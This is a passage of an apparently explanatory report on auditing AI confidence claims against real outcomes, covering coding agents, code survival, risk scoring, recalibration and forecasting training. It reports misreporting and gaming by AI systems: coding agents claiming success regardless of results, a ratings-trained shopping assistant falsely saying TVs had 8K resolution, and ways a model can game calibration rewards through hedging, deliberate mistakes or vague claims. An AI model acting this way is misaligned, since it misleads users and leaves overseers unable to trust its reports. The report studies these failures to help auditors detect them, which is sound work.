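Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell good patches from bad ones. Their AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 with the patch, barely better than guessing, and slightly higher before the work began (0.53 to 0.64), though that difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers become more confident when a patch looks plausible. In one patch that failed, a single added line was supposed to make a library website show an extra book identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that had to look for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave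 the patch a 25% chance.

Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, and it fell slightly more on patches that later succeeded. Its low estimate at the three-quarter mark therefore did not reflect insight into which patches would fail, either.

When models looked for bugs, the share of failed patches they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so they were closer to the actual success rate but no better at distinguishing good patches from bad ones. The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad patches, but 100 tasks are too few to confirm the difference.

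Asking several models does not solve the problem. Kaddour and colleagues treated any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. In estimates made before the work began, all three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Tests can also miss a failure altogether. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had coding agents carry out tasks in business software, such as filling orders within a budget. The agents almost always reported success, whatever the result. One agent, which had to buy only from American suppliers, chose those with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names instead of checking addresses. The code ran without an error, so the agent had no sign of the mistake, and a test that checks only whether code runs would miss it too.

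### Following a line of code after the merge

People may discover errors that the tests missed when they change the code. Most projects store their history in a system called Git as a series of *commits*, or saved sets of changes. The command *git blame* shows which commit last changed each line. Researchers can also run it in reverse, starting from the merge, to find the last commit in which a line still existed. The commit after that one changed or deleted the line.

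A simpler method looks for each line at its original line number, but this often gives wrong results. If a developer inserts 12 lines at the top of a file, line 40 becomes line 52, and the program finds different text at line 40 and records a change. Tracking programs therefore need to be checked too. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, compared tracking methods with the histories of 299 lines that one of the three researchers had read by hand. Only 36% of the modifications reported by line-number tracking were real. A method that followed each line through moves and renamed files was right 99% of the time when it reported a modification, but it missed about 7% of the real ones.

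To find the change that caused a bug, researchers often work backwards with SZZ, an algorithm published in 2005 and named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixed a bug, using its message or a linked bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. Use git blame to find the earlier commits that last touched those lines.
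4. Treat those commits as the likely cause.

In the shop, the engineer's fix might change a line that converts currencies. If the agent wrote that line, SZZ correctly identifies the agent's patch. If the agent only changed the line's indentation, SZZ could wrongly identify the same patch. If the fix only adds a missing check, SZZ has no old line to trace. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that changing how Git compares two versions of a file alters SZZ's answer for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. They also cite a study of five projects in which a third of the bug reports were mislabeled, which affects the first step.

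Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends. These lines are censored, like patients who are still well when follow-up stops, so researchers use the same survival methods. A *Kaplan–Meier curve* shows the estimated share of lines still unmodified after each number of days. To compare two groups, researchers calculate a *hazard ratio*, which is the modification rate among surviving lines in one group divided by the rate in the other. If developers modify 3% of the remaining AI-written lines each week and 2% of the remaining human-written ones, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the AI-written code lasts longer.

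### Does AI-written code last as long as human code?

Researchers have reached conflicting answers to this question. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab studied 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. They concluded that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects. In their later study, they analyzed the same lines 88 times, each with a different combination of reasonable choices, to test how much the answer depends on the method.

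The study separated Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, from GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise more closely. For Devin, the hazard ratio rose from well below 1 to well above 1.

| How the researchers counted | Hazard ratio, Devin against human code |
|---|---|
| Every line, including automatically generated files | 0.39 |
| Every line, without generated files | 0.90 |
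| The same, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 |
| The same as the second row, but only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 1.56 |

Generated files distort the first row. Most of them came from human pull requests, and when a project regenerates such a file, every line in it can count as modified. This made human code look short-lived. With these files included, 46.5% of the human lines counted as modified, compared with 25.0% without them.

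A single pull request of 36,537 lines accounts for the gap between the second and third rows. It contained 42% of Devin's lines, and developers modified only 5% of them. The longer follow-up raised the ratio mainly because it excluded this pull request and other recent ones. Each way of counting is valid, but they measure different things. An auditor who wants to know how often an agent's patches hold up should count patches, since each patch is one claim.

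The treatment of uncertainty mattered even more. Of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across all projects, 15 found that developers modified Devin's code significantly sooner. Those analyses treated every line as independent, which made their intervals about 50 times too narrow. Lines from the same project are related, because one commit can reformat hundreds of them. When Rahman and colleagues clustered the errors by pull request, nine of the 22 analyses still found a difference. When they clustered by project, only three did, about as many as when they randomly shuffled the labels that showed who wrote each pull request.

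This does not show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 projects contained both, and comparisons within those projects could detect only differences of about threefold or more in either direction. Developers could be modifying Devin's code twice as fast as human code, a difference too small for these comparisons to detect.

The result for the supervised tools was more stable. With errors clustered by project, their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and less time in only one. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to be modified than human lines in the same projects. However, in a sample of 200 pull requests labeled as human, an estimated 5.5% showed signs that an AI tool had written the code or its description.

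### Most edits are not corrections

Even a correctly tracked edit is weak evidence that the original code was wrong. Developers also change code to add features, speed it up or match a new style. Rahman and colleagues had three language models classify the purpose of about 5,300 commits that modified the code in their study, then corrected the results for the models' errors. Only about one modification in four fixed a defect, and the share was nearly the same for Devin, the supervised tools and people.

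Commit messages can be misleading too. In one project, a commit whose message began with "fix:" was the first to modify 128 of Devin's lines, but it only restyled the code so that an automated formatting check would pass. A keyword-based classifier counted it as a bug fix, while two of the three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code.

The method used to classify code changes can reverse the direction of a result. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects for about a year. Developers modified agents' code about as often as human code overall, but made corrective changes to it at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar analysis to their own data. The hazard ratio for corrective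 changes was 0.68 when keywords took priority in classifying the changes and 1.37 when language models classified them, and neither was clearly different from 1.

Checking whether a later fix corrects the audited change is more informative. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did this for 4,505 merged pull requests from AI agents. For 22.9% of them, someone merged a bug fix to at least one of the same files within 30 days. The researchers compared each fix with the original change, partly by hand but mostly with a language model they had checked against human judgments. Only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix that corrected the change itself.

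An auditor's choice between these two counts could decide whether an agent passes. Suppose an agent had stated 95% confidence in each of these changes. If any later fix to the same file counted as an error, its measured accuracy would be 77% and it would look badly overconfident. If only confirmed corrections counted, its measured accuracy would be 95.5% and it would look well calibrated. The second count is closer to what the auditor wants to know, but it leaves out errors that nobody found or fixed within 30 days.

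Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents with people working in the same projects over the same period. The odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Together with Xia and Miller's result, this suggests that agents' code needed somewhat more repair, although the re-analysis by Rahman and colleagues shows that such a difference can easily disappear.

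### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

Reverts are an imperfect sign that code was faulty. Developers sometimes revert sound code, for example when a product launch is postponed, and they repair many faulty changes without reverting them. A revert still seems like stronger evidence of a fault than an edit, because someone decided to undo the change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied reverts at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

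Reverts per developer rose, but by less than pull requests overall, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

These figures count pull requests that undo earlier work, but they do not show which changes were undone, so they cannot be used to calculate how often AI-written code was reverted. To calculate that rate, an auditor would have to link each revert to the pull request it undid and check who or what wrote the original code.

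Reverts also depend on someone noticing a problem, and human review declined at the company. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. If developers found fewer errors as a result, the revert rate could have stayed low while quality declined. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out defects, incidents or maintenance costs that their measures would miss.

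### Predicting which changes will cause an outage

Meta has more direct evidence of which code changes cause faults. When a severe fault affects its users, the company investigates and experts identify the cause, often a specific code change. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) used these findings to build the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a pull request), which predicts whether a change will cause a severe fault.

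The researchers trained a language model on past code changes, labeled by whether experts had linked them to incidents. The model reads a change's title, test plan and code, and the change's score is the probability the model gives to the label "1", which means the change will cause an incident. The researchers tested the model on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents, and asked how many incidents Meta would have prevented by blocking the changes with the highest scores.

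| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught by blocking at random | Caught by Meta's existing statistical model | Caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score is useful for ranking changes, but a high score does not mean that a change will probably fail. Blocking the riskiest 5% would have stopped about 9,050 changes, of which only about 80 had caused incidents. That is under 1%, though still about five times the rate for all changes. The score is also not a probability, because the researchers trained the model on one harmful change for every five harmless ones to give it enough examples to learn from, while only about one in 600 changes in the test data was harmful.

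Using the score to block changes makes the score harder to check. Meta does this at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix faults, and more strictly during busy periods such as the Black Friday shopping season. Developers can rewrite a blocked change, wait until the restriction ends, or ask a manager for an exception. If they rewrite it, the original version never runs, and nobody learns whether it would have caused an incident. This is the selective labels problem again, with blocking based on the score replacing the judge's decision. Changes that managers let through do have outcomes, but managers presumably choose the ones that seem safest or most urgent.

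Retraining the model on these records could also teach it that risky code is safe, because developers fixed the code after a warning, just as doctors treat patients a model flags.

Meta still gets some evidence from the periods when it blocks nothing, because changes with high risk scores go live then. But traffic is heavier on Black Friday, so a change that works in March might fail in November. Meta could release a random sample of blocked changes during busy periods, but the test results suggest that 1,000 changes from the riskiest 5% would cause about nine incidents, which few companies would accept during their busiest week. It would be less risky to score every change during the unrestricted periods and save the original version of each change blocked at other times, but the evidence would be less direct.

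Meta reports that the score let developers release more than 10,000 changes during a major event in 2024, when Meta would previously have stopped all such releases. It says the effect on its services was minimal but doesn't say how many incidents occurred. At the rates in the earlier test, 10,000 typical changes would cause about 17 incidents, and 10,000 from the safer half would cause about four. An actual count would let outsiders judge whether the score worked as well in use as it had on past data.

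### When maintainers rule on a vulnerability

An AI system that reports a vulnerability can sometimes prove its claim immediately by including a working attack. Otherwise the claim remains unconfirmed until a maintainer has time to investigate.

In June 2025, the security company XBOW described the outcomes of about 1,060 reports from its AI system on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and had acknowledged but not fixed another 303. Another 208 reports duplicated other people's, 245 were closed as "informative" or "not applicable", and 158 were still waiting for a decision.

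The share of confirmed reports is 12% if only a fix counts, and about 60% if acknowledged reports and duplicates count too. A duplicate is useless to the company that receives it, but it usually means that the AI system was right. The rule for counting duplicates should therefore be set in the claim record before any rulings arrive. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so neither figure gives the error rate of the AI system alone. Newer systems may do better.

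Maintainers can only judge the reports they have time to read. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026, largely because of poor reports written with AI. Fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. People wrote some of those reports without AI, so these figures don't measure how often AI systems are wrong.

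A maintainer who has just read 19 false reports may dismiss the twentieth too quickly, so an auditor should ask an independent expert to re-examine a random sample of the rejected reports. The auditor should also count unanswered reports as pending rather than wrong.

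## Using the results to correct models and decide when to rely on them

An organisation can use resolved claims to correct the percentages a system reports, to decide which claims need no human review, or to train the model. More extensive changes tend to need more resolved claims. Testing whether a correction worked requires claims that weren't used to make it.

### Translating stated confidence into observed accuracy

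*Recalibration* replaces a stated confidence with the accuracy of past claims made at that level. In the earlier examples, 940 of 1,000 claims made at 97% were right, as were 488 of 500 made at 99%. The hospital can therefore display 97% as 94% and 99% as 97.6%.

To correct a claim made at 98%, the hospital needs a rule for the values in between. A standard one is *Platt scaling*, which fits a straight line to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

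corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b*

With these results, *a* is 0.85 and *b* is −0.21, so 98% becomes 95.7%. The same line turns 99.9% into 99.7%, but this figure is a guess because the hospital has no resolved claims at that level.

Two other common methods are *temperature scaling*, which only divides the log-odds by a constant, and *isotonic regression*, which fits a series of steps that never go down. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compared all three methods on 11 small open models, with school science questions and questions designed around common misconceptions. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so it fails when a model is always more than half sure and usually wrong. The smallest model got 22% of the misconception questions right. Temperature scaling cut its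 expected calibration error (ECE) from 63 percentage points to 28, while Platt scaling cut it to 6. Isotonic regression did about as well as Platt scaling overall, but it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into about five, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

Platt and temperature scaling keep claims in the same order, so they can't improve AUROC. The hospital learns that claims made with 97% confidence are right 94% of the time, but not which six patients in 100 have a clot. Each combination of model and task also needs its own correction. In Shen's tests, a single temperature for all models and tasks left an average ECE of 15.7 points. Using a separate temperature for each task lowered it only to 15.5, while using one for each combination of model and task lowered it to 7.2.

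### Corrections that fail on new questions

A correction can use a claim's content as well as its stated probability. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a language model with about one billion parameters. It takes a forecasting question and another model's forecast, and outputs a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one.

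The range comes from Beta distributions, which have two parameters, *α* and *β*, and a mean of *α*/(*α* + *β*). Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but the second is much narrower, which indicates more certainty that the probability is near 60%. The calibrator blends five Beta distributions. The blend's mean is the corrected forecast, and its spread measures how uncertain that forecast is.

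A yes-or-no outcome provides little information about how wide the range should be, so Dai and colleagues also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket. They trained it on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Brier score fell from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 under Platt scaling.

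The test that matters more for an auditor used 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a site that had supplied none of the training data. These are the results for forecasts by Qwen3-32B, an open model:

| Correction | ECE on Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE on Kalshi | Brier score on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.244 |
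| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.228 |

The two older methods improved calibration on the sites they were fitted to but made it worse on Kalshi. The different mix of questions is a likely reason. Qwen3-32B's uncorrected forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 80% of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions but only about 60% of the Kalshi ones, although its AUROC was about the same for both groups. This suggests that most questions on the first two sites resolved the same way, so pushing every forecast towards the usual answer would help there but do harm elsewhere. The new calibrator takes the question as input, so it can adjust its correction to the kind of forecast, but its Brier score on Kalshi was only a little better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

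### Letting a system act alone

A *reliance threshold* is the confidence above which a system may act without human review. Saka's cost rule for legal decisions gives the error rate an organisation can tolerate. The organisation then needs resolved claims to show that the system stays within it. Shen's procedure for this, *certified deferral*, works as follows:

1. The organisation sets a maximum error rate and gathers resolved claims (200 in Shen's tests).
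2. For each possible threshold, it counts the claims at or above that confidence and the errors among them.
3. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate, made stricter to allow for the number of thresholds tried.
4. It picks the lowest threshold whose limit is within the maximum and sends everything below that to a person. If no threshold passes, a person decides every case.

When the maximum allowed error rate was 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and task passed, and none passed at 10%. The largest Qwen model could answer 99.8% of the science questions on its own, with 8.1% of those answers wrong, but only 43.6% of the misconception questions, with 14.2% of those answers wrong.

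Trying more thresholds increases the number of error-free claims needed. Supporting an error rate below 1% takes about 300 claims without an error if a hospital tests a single threshold. If it tries 20 thresholds, it needs about 600 error-free claims above the one it chooses.

The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the 200. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to the misconception questions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) found the same weakness in programs that estimate whether a model's reasoning is correct. When a threshold was reused on a new task, the error rate exceeded its target in 40 of the 45 comparisons where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. A hospital that extends a system from routine clinics to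 intensive care should therefore set a new threshold.

Balaji also points out that these guarantees limit how often the whole procedure fails, and that refusing to approve any threshold never counts as a failure. If a procedure may fail 10% of the time but approves a threshold in only 5% of audits, every approval could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In one simulated setting, the procedure approved a threshold in 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those approvals were wrong, though usually by a small margin. Someone relying on such an approval should ask how often the procedure grants one.

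### Training a model on what happened

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one will become overconfident, because the score rewards only accuracy. A proper scoring rule also rewards calibration.

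In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. It saw each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions let it memorise the outcomes.

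The researchers tested the model on 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its forecasts for each. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. Their expected calibration error was 0.062, down from 0.089 before training.

The researchers trained an early version with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, and it made far too many extreme forecasts. It put 39% of them below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. This happened because GRPO divides the scores for each question by their spread.

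Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model produces two forecasts, 80% and 95%. Under the Brier score, the 95% forecast does better by 0.04 if the event happens and worse by 0.26 if it doesn't, so the 80% forecast is better on average. Dividing each gap by the spread of the two scores makes the gaps equal in size. The 95% forecast then scores better four times out of five and worse by the same amount once, so training favours it.

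Bereket and Leskovec (2025) confirmed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by training a model to predict the results of gene experiments. Removing the division lowered its ECE from 0.292 to 0.036 and hardly changed its accuracy. Turtel and colleagues also removed the division, which cut the share of extreme forecasts to 8%. Some answers then turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for that too.

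Outcomes are also a noisy guide for training, because a good forecast of 80% still looks wrong one time in five. In the master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured this effect using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A small model trained on the true answers got about 75% of them right. To imitate real events, Levy then used a weighted coin flip to replace each training answer with 0 or 100. The model trained this way got about 65% right, no better than a model rewarded only for using the correct format.

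Levy then used current market prices as the training target, which also avoids waiting for events to resolve. After training on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters matched market prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This comparison measures agreement with the market rather than accuracy, since the market can be wrong. Training on actual outcomes failed because the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

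In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledges that the thesis used GRPO with the faulty division, which weakens its findings about outcomes. The flaw normally pushes forecasts to extremes, so it doesn't readily explain why these models settled on 50%, which Levy attributed to noise. Turtel and colleagues had far more questions and a corrected method, which may be why training on outcomes worked for them.

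*Future-as-Label*, a follow-up by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), supports this. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 resolved questions. The model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

Training may still not be worthwhile. On Dai and colleagues' test questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, the model from *Future-as-Label* had a Brier score of 0.137, while the untrained Qwen3-32B with the small calibrator had a slightly better 0.133. The two approaches used different data, and Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for a comparison using the same data, model and amount of computing.

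### Ratings given with hindsight

Many chatbots learn from people's ratings. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, so a model can earn a better rating by making the person too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome of following the advice before rating it.

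Their main test used a shopping assistant. A larger language model played a customer who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked about three products and decided whether to buy one. The model also simulated what happened next and rated the assistant. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given once the customer knew whether the product met the requirement. The first version learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

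The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two assistants.

| Result for human users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

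Hindsight simulation works partly because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading them, even if the simulation is inaccurate. But an inaccurate simulation can still teach the assistant false things. In the shopping test, the researchers knew the truth because they had written the product details, whereas a hospital's simulator could only estimate whether a patient has a clot.

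### How a model can game the score

The shopping assistant learned to please its raters, and a model could likewise learn to please an adjudicator who reads its explanations. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate language model used later news reports to determine each event's outcome without seeing the forecasts, so the forecasting model could not influence its decisions.

Hedging is harder to prevent. A model that has not learned to do better can safely answer 50% every time, and it can even look well calibrated. An auditor should therefore check whether training improved the model's ranking of claims as well as its calibration.

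Some rewards favour deliberate mistakes over honest attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for poor calibration. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly and states 60% confidence. If the penalty is the log score, its expected reward is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 points. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher, at zero. If the penalty is the Brier score, the honest attempt averages 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 points, while the deliberate mistake still scores zero.

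A model that generates its own claims can avoid being checked by making them vague. If unresolved claims are left out of the score, a claim too vague to check receives no penalty, while a well-calibrated 80% claim receives an average Brier penalty of 0.16. The forecasting studies prevented this by choosing the questions for the model. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study also gave the model the worst possible score whenever it failed to state a probability. An organisation whose system writes its own claims could apply a fixed penalty to each claim that never resolves, though this would also discourage useful claims that are hard to check.

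Results used to train or correct a model also can't provide a fair test of it. In the recalibration example, the corrected percentages match the hospital's past results exactly because the hospital fitted them to those results, so it needs other claims to find out whether the correction works. Turtel and colleagues (2025) tested their model only on forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved. A hospital could do the same and also keep a random share of its claims out of all training.

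Even a separate check loses value if developers keep selecting whatever scores best on it. Balaji had models produce 32 answers to each problem and keep the one the checking program rated highest. In three of the four cases where the program approved any answers, the error rate among the approved answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target.

### When the model has changed before the answer arrives

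By the time a hospital has 90-day outcomes for a system, the developer may have replaced the model, and the hospital may not know. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for checking how transparent AI providers are, including whether they disclose which version runs behind a chatbot and whether they repeat safety evaluations after an update.

A correction fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested confidence estimates on versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. For one model answering quiz questions, an estimate based on how consistently the model gave an answer ranked right and wrong answers almost as well as an estimate trained on the later versions themselves, with AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.890. On questions that one version got right and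 another got wrong, the consistency estimate scored 0.760 and the trained estimate 0.825. Estimates trained only on earlier versions also fell short on these questions, though training on several versions at once helped. An old correction can therefore look sound on average but fail on questions where the update changed the model's answers.

In *replay*, the hospital runs stored charts through the new model and compares its claims with outcomes the hospital already knows. The hospital can then fit a new correction before using the model on any patients, without waiting for new outcomes.

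Replay also helps with charts whose outcomes are still unknown. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method in which both models judge the same cases and people check only the cases where the models disagree. Suppose the models give different yes-or-no answers for 40 of 1,000 charts, and follow-up shows that the new model was right in 28 and the old one in 12. The new model made 16 fewer errors, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 60. The hospital still doesn't know how often the new model is wrong, because both models could have made the same mistakes on the other 960 charts.

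An average can also hide harm to a particular group. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports that an update can appear to have only local effects on average while completely changing the results for one category of cases. The hospital should compare the models separately for groups it cares about, such as pregnant patients.

Replay requires the hospital to have kept the original inputs, and even then it can mislead. If the old system chose which tests to order, the chart lacks results that the new system might have requested. If doctors treated patients because of the old system's warnings, the outcomes partly reflect those warnings. For public events, the new system's training data may have included the answers. Replay can therefore show that a new system is worse more reliably than it can prove that one is safe, and the hospital still needs to check new claims after the switch.

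If the adjudicator is a language model, it can change too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching to a new version changed more verdicts than rerunning the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen models and 35 for Gemma models. A system could therefore appear to improve because the new adjudicator is more lenient. The hospital can detect this by having the new adjudicator re-judge cases with known answers.

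### Does calibration carry over to claims that never resolve?

Many claims are never settled, such as a claim that a program has no hidden flaws or that a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. If training on forecasts taught a model to recognise when it is unsure about any kind of claim, its confidence in these claims might also become more accurate.

Several studies found that calibration carries over to other subjects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model on forecasting questions improved its calibration on other kinds of questions. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics answered few obscure factual questions correctly, but its confidence was about as well calibrated as that of much stronger models. *CALIBER* (2026) also found that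 gains from mathematics training carried over to two question sets on other subjects.

Other results show that the benefit can shrink or reverse. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a learned correction transferred fairly well between similar sets of questions but less well when one set concerned little-known people and things. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted to easier arithmetic problems improved calibration on harder ones, but those fitted to harder problems generally worsened it on easier ones.

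Dai and colleagues' Kalshi test gave mixed results. The model from *Future-as-Label* had an ECE of 0.159, worse than the 0.097 of the same model without the training. The model from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* had an ECE of 0.093, better than the 0.116 of its untrained version. The second model was trained on about ten times as many questions, in a wider range of formats, which may have helped.

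All of these studies had to test the models on questions with known answers, because nobody can directly measure calibration on claims that never resolve. They show that calibration sometimes carries over to a new subject, but whatever keeps a claim from resolving may also make it harder to judge.

A hospital can partly test whether a correction will work on claims that never resolve by fitting it to claims that resolve within a week and trying it on claims that take three months. If the correction fails on the slower claims, the hospital has little reason to trust it on those that never resolve. If it works, the hospital has more reason to use it, but should still let the system do less on its own when nobody will find out whether it was right.

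## How organisations can make the checks routine

Recalibration, reliance thresholds and retraining all need a steady supply of resolved claims, and a one-off study provides only one batch. An organisation therefore has to record claims, collect outcomes and act on the results as part of its ordinary work. Weather services have done this for decades.

### How weather services check their forecasts

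In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, published the results of 2,803 tornado predictions, 96.6% of which were correct. Critics soon pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, and the dispute led to better ways of scoring forecasts. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score. In 1965 the bureau began giving the public a percentage chance of rain nationwide.

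A 30% chance of rain in a US forecast usually means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a given point, such as the official rain gauge, within 12 hours. After the 12 hours, a program compares the gauge reading with the stored forecast. Nobody chooses which forecasts to check, and the forecast can't influence the gauge.

These checks take little extra work because weather services need the measurements anyway. Each new forecast starts from the current state of the weather, so the readings used to check yesterday's forecast also go into tomorrow's. Forecasts and measurements also cover the same places and times, and the outcomes are known within days. A hospital can reduce the work in the same way by collecting outcomes that have a second use. For example, a phone call on day 90 can reveal a missed clot, or that a patient has stopped taking a prescribed drug.

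Tornado warnings are harder to check because instruments don't record every tornado. Weather offices rely on damage surveys and reports from the public, so they can miss tornadoes where few people live. The office that issued a warning often collects the reports too, and its staff have more reason to search where they warned of a tornado than where they didn't.

The hospital autopsy had no such second use to keep it going. US hospitals stopped having to meet a minimum autopsy rate in 1971, and nobody pays them per autopsy. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, includes the cost in its general payments to hospitals, so a hospital receives the same amount if it performs none. Any autopsies it does perform may also reveal its mistakes.

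### What fails when a part is missing

To check AI judgments routinely, an organisation needs a record of the AI's claims, a source of outcomes, a random audit, an independent adjudicator, a person responsible for the check, with a budget, and an agreed response to bad results.

The software should write the claim record when it makes the claim, and nobody should be able to edit it later. Any correction should be a new, dated entry. Without a fixed record, people rely on memory, and the trial lawyers who forecast their own cases remembered doing better than they had. The record should also include the model version, which a hospital may have to require in its contract with the supplier.

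An *outcome feed* brings later evidence, such as return visits, scans, rulings or reverted code, back to the claim it concerns. It needs a shared identifier, such as a patient or case number, and it must distinguish "no error" from "nobody looked". The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes a feed that failed to make this distinction. When a camera in a police car recognises the licence plate of a wanted vehicle, officers can choose an outcome from a list. If they choose nothing, the software records "no action taken". That entry accounted for 4,575 of the 5,911 different plates that set off alerts in August and September 2025, and nobody can tell how many of those entries reflect an officer's decision. For cameras on car roofs, the department recorded no outcomes.

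Organisations need a random audit because complaints give a distorted picture. Asking users for feedback has the same weakness. In their NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues quote an expert who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

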